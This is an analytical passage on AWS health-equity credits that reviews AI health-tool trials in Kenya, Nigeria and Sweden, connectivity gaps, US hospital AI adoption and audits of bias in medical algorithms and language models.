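The two randomized trials in Kenya included some results on nutrition, though it was not their main subject. Agweyu and colleagues checked whether AI Consult helped clinical officers recognize acute malnutrition in children. The odds of a diagnosis were 9% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 50% lower to 64% higher, so the trial provides almost no evidence either way. The result for referrals to a nutritionist was just as uncertain.

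Officers with the tool classed fewer people as being at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers think the AI may have helped officers recognize that some of these people already had diabetes, which would be an improvement. Yet patients with a diagnosis were about equally likely to start treatment in both groups. In the PROMPTS trial, 94% of mothers invited to join said they fed their baby only breast milk, compared with 93% of the others. Most mothers were already doing what the messages recommended, so Vatsa and colleagues had little chance of finding an effect.

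These results concern diagnosis and advice, which help only if families can get suitable food. A clinical officer can correctly identify a malnourished child and refer the family to a nutritionist, but the child will not gain weight if the family cannot afford the recommended food. The results are not evidence of what would happen if credits paid for software at a food bank or an aid agency.

A trial of a food programme would not necessarily show this either. Suppose a charity gives people with diabetes groceries and advice from a dietitian, uses a cloud database to organize deliveries, and compares their blood sugar with that of people who receive nothing. Any improvement would be due mainly to the food and the dietitian. If blood sugar did not change, the software might still have worked perfectly. To measure the software's own effect, the charity would have to give both groups the same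 food and organize the deliveries differently.

Software that chooses who receives food or cash has to be tested differently. If a model identifies poor households more accurately than the existing rules, more of the aid will reach people who need it, which can be valuable even if the total stays the same. But accuracy is a process measure, and whether recipients become healthier depends on how much they receive and what else they lack.

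### What the tools needed besides computing

All of these tools relied on health services that already worked. Penda had used cloud-based patient records since 2017, and its own quality and IT teams spent months adjusting AI Consult. Before trying language models, Penda added simple automatic reminders for common conditions to the records. Korom and colleagues report that within a year of introducing these reminders and other quality measures, Penda raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. A clinic that still keeps paper records might gain more from such basic software than from an AI model, and AWS credits could pay for the hosting.

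PROMPTS needed people to enrol women at the facilities, staff to take over difficult questions, and nurses to do the additional check-ups. In Sweden, a radiologist still read every scan. The trials also depended on staff. In Kenya, researchers phoned thousands of patients to find out how they were. A recipient of credits that wanted to know whether its tool worked would have to pay for such calls in some other way.

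The AI itself was cheap by comparison. At 4 cents per patient and 1,000 patients a day, a network like Penda would spend about $14,600 a year on the model. An average award under the Health Equity Initiative, about $149,000, would cover ten years of that spending, although credits now expire after two. The network could use more of its award for hosting patient records and other software. But the price of the model is unlikely to be what stops a clinic from using this kind of AI aid.

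Recipients may also get better or worse results than the trials did. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool could help more where care is worse. But weaker clinics have fewer people to adapt the tool, respond to its warnings and treat the patients it identifies. The Nigerian health workers made many mistakes that AI could have corrected, but the physicians at the clinic saw little improvement.

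These studies all compared people with and without a tool, so none of them tested the effect of giving credits to organizations. More than 750,000 women had already enrolled in PROMPTS by November 2021, when its trial began and the Health Equity Initiative was in its first year. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's head of technology, later told AWS that its support had been "instrumental" in helping the service grow, and that the service's accuracy in reading and sorting women's messages had risen from 78% to 88%. That improvement may well have helped some women get care sooner, but the trial cannot show how much the credits contributed to it or whether Jacaranda would have achieved it with another funder's money.

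## Who AI health tools reach and who is left out: observational studies and audits

The trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Sweden measured a tool's average effect, mostly on people who had already come for care. To close a health equity gap, a tool also has to reach people who usually miss out and help them more than it helps everyone else, so a tool that does well in a trial can still widen the gap.

### How a gap can grow when everyone gains

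Suppose a charity uses AWS credits to run an agent that phones new mothers and books their check-ups. Half of the mothers live in a town, where 60% already attend check-ups, and half live in villages, where 40% do. Among mothers who answer, the agent raises attendance by 10 percentage points in both places. But it reaches 80% of the mothers in the town and only 30% of those in the villages, where fewer women have a phone.

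Each group's gain is the share of mothers reached multiplied by the effect on those mothers. That gives 8 points in the town (0.8 × 10) and 3 points in the villages (0.3 × 10).

| | Town | Villages | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Agent for everyone | 68% | 43% | 55.5% | 25 points |
| Agent for villages only | 60% | 43% | 51.5% | 17 points |
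| Agent for everyone, plus home visits to villagers it cannot reach | 68% | 50% | 59% | 18 points |

The last row assumes that a home visit works as well as a call. The agent alone leaves both groups better off and raises the average by 5.5 points, which would count as a success in a trial. But it also widens the gap between the groups by a quarter, even though it is equally useful to every mother who answers.

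Withholding the agent from the town would narrow the gap, but it would help village mothers only if the charity spent the savings in the villages. The home visits raise the average and narrow the gap slightly, but they need health workers, and credits cannot be used to pay their wages.

### Phones and internet access

About 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not, according to the latest count by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) also reports how internet use differs between groups.

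| Better-connected group | Share online | Less-connected group | Share online |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% | Rural residents | 63% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% | Everyone else | 74% |
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% |

The difference between rich and poor countries is by far the largest. Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. At least a 3G signal is available to 97% of people, and only about 250 million lack one, so some 1.7 billion of those offline could connect if they had a suitable phone, the money and the skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual target of 2%. AWS credits pay for servers and do not reduce patients' phone bills.

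Women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The gap is about 25% in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and it tends to be two to three times as wide in rural areas as in cities. People report the price of handsets and a lack of reading and digital skills as the main obstacles. GSMA represents mobile operators, which would profit if more women went online, but ITU's separate count also shows women behind men.

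The gender gap in access depends on the kind of phone a tool needs. Women are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone, but only 7% less likely to own any mobile phone, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026). A service that uses calls or text messages, such as PROMPTS, therefore has about half the gender gap of a smartphone app. It would still miss many people in low-income countries, where only 57% of those aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, according to ITU. Some people without a phone can borrow one, but a relative may then receive a call about their pregnancy or HIV test.

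Developers can reduce these problems. Oky, a period tracker that UNICEF supports and AWS helps to host, works offline, on older smartphones and on shared devices, and doesn't ask for identifying information. AWS reports that Oky has more than a million users and is available in over 25 languages. The number of users is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how many of the girls using Oky had no other source of reliable information.

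If the tool is for staff, like Penda's AI Consult, patients don't need a phone, but they have to reach a clinic that has it.

### Which hospitals adopt AI

Most of the detailed evidence on adoption comes from the United States. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* compares hospitals that use machine learning in their patient records with those that do not. The researchers estimated how much each hospital characteristic mattered, holding the others constant.

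| Hospital characteristic | Difference in likelihood of adoption, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a health system | +26.8 (22.4 to 31.3) |
| Buys its records software from a leading supplier | +20.6 (17.1 to 24.0) |
| Large rather than small | +15.2 (9.4 to 21.0) |
| In a metropolitan area | +4.3 (0.8 to 7.8) |
| Critical access hospital (a small, usually remote hospital with special federal funding) | −8.4 (−12.4 to −4.4) |

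Hospitals' use of AI is linked much more strongly to belonging to a larger organization than to being in a city. A rural hospital in a big health system may well have AI when an independent city hospital does not. The comparison cannot prove that joining a system causes adoption, because hospitals that join may already differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

The pattern persisted in 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which uses that year's American Hospital Association survey, found that hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI. The difference was 16 points for generative AI, perhaps because a ready-made language model is easier for an independent hospital to adopt.

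In the same survey, 77% of hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients got it only from the supplier of their records software, and AWS credits will not pay for a hospital to change that supplier. Credits could help more with patient chatbots built on AWS, because 83% of hospitals with a chatbot for patients got it only from other sources.

Uneven adoption adds to uneven access. If three-quarters of the town's mothers in the example used clinics that offered the agent, but only half of the village mothers did, the gains would shrink to 6 points in the town and 1.5 in the villages, a fourfold difference. The real gap may be even wider, because people without phones often live near the clinics without AI.

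### Which hospitals check their AI

A hospital that adopts a model also needs to know whether it works on local patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model that Epic, a large supplier of records software, sold for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher risk score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It had done far better in its original evaluation.

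Among 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% checked accuracy on their own data and 44% checked for bias. Well-resourced hospitals ran these checks more often than rural hospitals, critical access hospitals and those in deprived areas. The hospitals least like the places where developers build models are therefore also the least likely to check them for errors.

Hospitals are increasingly testing their AI models for accuracy and bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of adopting hospitals that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, while the share that tested for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. But these figures are self-reported. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions that ask what proportion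 of its predictive AI a hospital has evaluated. A quick look at a few records and a careful study could both count as an evaluation.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure precisely how well a model works, and money for computing cannot solve that. If a hospital has 20 patients with sepsis in a year, a model that catches 80% of such cases in the long run could easily catch anything from 60% to 95% of them by chance alone. Comparing women with men, or two ethnic groups, would leave even fewer cases in each group. Several small hospitals could get a useful answer by pooling their records, and credits could pay to store and analyse them.

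### How accuracy differs between patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) is probably the best-known audit of a medical algorithm. US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The researchers compared its risk scores with the health records of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

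The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Black patients' care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to it, so the algorithm treated them as healthier. The researchers calculated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, discusses the audit and reports that 62% of respondents were concerned that AI could replicate human biases.

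Later studies found differences by age and ethnicity. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of hospital AI, describes KATE, a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children. Children might still be safer with KATE if nurses make more mistakes, so a hospital would need to compare KATE's accuracy with that of its nurses before rejecting the tool. The review also describes a COVID-19 model that worked very well for Asian patients and poorly for white patients, so the disadvantaged group is not always the one people expect.

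Language models take free text as input, so medically irrelevant details can influence their advice. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, for example by race, income or housing. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income. They also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary, which shows that bias can lead to unnecessary care as well as too little.

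The way a patient writes can also affect the advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, stray spaces and uncertain or dramatic wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. These changes made four language models 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. The models also made about 7% more errors for women. These results are especially concerning for services that answer patients' texts, because people with little schooling are likely to make more typing errors and may most need a correct answer.

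*Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2024) compared AI answers to health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Correctness was 18% lower on average in the other three languages than in English. The study mainly tested GPT-3.5, which was already old, and Spanish, Chinese and Hindi all have far more text online than most African languages.

These audits used written questions and cases, so they measured advice rather than harm to patients. Current models are much more capable than those in the audits and probably make fewer errors for everyone, but the differences may remain even if average accuracy is higher. If the agent in the example worked half as well in the villagers' language, their gain would fall again, from 1.5 points to 0.75, which is an eighth of the gain in the town.

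### The figures behind the women's and children's area

AWS justifies its second area partly by gaps in research, citing figures of 5% for women's health's share of funding and up to half for children's medicines. Robinson repeats both figures without giving a year, country or definition, and AWS does the same with the 5% figure in its own article on women's health.

The 5% most likely comes from an estimate of global research and development spending in 2020, often broken down into 4% for women's cancers and 1% for all other conditions specific to women. The consulting firm McKinsey published the 1% in *Unlocking opportunities in women's healthcare* (2022). If this is the origin, the figure measures spending on diseases that affect only or mainly women, such as ovarian cancer or endometriosis. A heart disease trial would not count toward the 5%, even if all its participants were women.

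Using a different method, the US National Academies estimated in *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2024) that 8.8% of National Institutes of Health research spending between 2013 and 2023 went to women's health. Both figures are low, and conditions such as endometriosis may well deserve more money. But neither measures whether women are missing from research on diseases that affect both sexes, which is the problem that more inclusive datasets would address.

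The figure for children is similar to those found in surveys of hospital prescribing. In one of the best-known surveys, Conroy and colleagues (2000) followed 624 children on wards in five European countries. Of 2,262 prescriptions, 46% were for medicines that were unlicensed or "off-label", meaning the regulator had not approved them for that age, dose or use. Of the children, 67% received at least one such medicine.

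Doctors may have good trial evidence for an off-label use that the manufacturer never asked a regulator to approve. The European survey is also about 25 years old, and both the European Union and the United States have since introduced rules that require or reward studies in children. "Up to half" is therefore a plausible upper estimate of how often doctors prescribe off-label, but it probably overstates how often they do so without evidence.

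### What better datasets could mend

More data would help most where developers have left a group out. The review of hospital AI describes a model for predicting readmissions whose training data were more than 75% white and less than 2% Hispanic and Asian. Adding records from the missing groups could make such a model more accurate for them and would at least let researchers measure the error. According to Vota, the Health Equity Initiative accepted projects of this kind, including work to clean existing datasets so that they recorded race, sex or disability more accurately.

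AWS also hosts open breast cancer datasets and lists their sizes. One from Emory University has 3.4 million mammograms, while one from Guy's Hospital in London has 1,523 images of lymph nodes from only 177 patients. For equity, the number of patients matters more than the number of images. A group that made up 10% of the London patients would have about 18 people, too few to test whether a model worked for them.

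The bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found arose because the algorithm's developer chose to predict costs. The hospital already had data on patients' illnesses, so better datasets would not have prevented it. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%. Recipients who build models for choosing patients could make the same improvement at very little expense.

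Data from hospitals and apps also leave out people who use neither. If women in remote villages rarely see a doctor, even a complete set of the country's medical records will contain little about them. Somebody has to visit them, ask for their consent and examine them, and credits don't cover this fieldwork.

A large set of records could show which doses of a medicine doctors give children and how often children have side effects. It could not reliably show which dose works best, because doctors give sicker children different doses. Finding the best dose usually requires a trial, or at least careful measurements of how children's bodies process the drug.

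### Who can apply for credits

The programme's selection process could repeat the pattern among US hospitals. If AWS carries over the rules of its education programme, applicants will have to estimate their own cloud costs and confirm that they can build the project. A health system with an IT department could do this in an afternoon, but a clinic with two nurses and a paper register may not know how to start. Most of the smallest clinics would then not apply, so they would not be counted among the rejected applicants.

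AWS could reply that small clinics do not need to apply, because an organization with engineers can build one tool for hundreds of clinics. This is cheaper and probably safer than each clinic building its own. Medic, a recipient of the Health Equity Initiative, for example, maintains the Community Health Toolkit, free software that community health workers use to follow pregnancies and refer patients. When it joined the programme, Medic aimed to support more than 120,000 users by 2025. AWS has since put the number at over 182,000 health workers in 24 countries.

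Community health workers often visit families at home, so a mother can benefit from the software without owning a phone. These visits resemble the home visits in the example, which raised the average the most and still narrowed the gap. But Medic's figures measure reach, and AWS does not break them down by income or distance from a clinic. They also don't show how much of the growth depended on credits, since governments and other partners pay the health workers and run many of the systems.

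The randomized trial of PROMPTS provides stronger evidence that a capable organization can help patients at clinics that could not have built the tool themselves. The facilities that offered the service did not have to write any software, and women there still reported small improvements in care. The trial does not show that PROMPTS narrowed a gap between groups of women, which would require comparing its effects on richer and poorer women, or on those with and without their own phone.

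The average award under the earlier programme, $149,000, would come to about $7,500 for each of the roughly 20 facilities that offered PROMPTS in the trial. Few clinics could justify hiring an engineer to obtain that amount. But relying on larger organizations lets them decide which clinics get the tool. A company that earns money from each patient has a reason to start with busy clinics in places with good internet. AWS could counter this by favouring applicants who commit to serving remote clinics. It already asks applicants to the education programme to explain how their project addresses disparities and to complete two surveys on its reach and impact.
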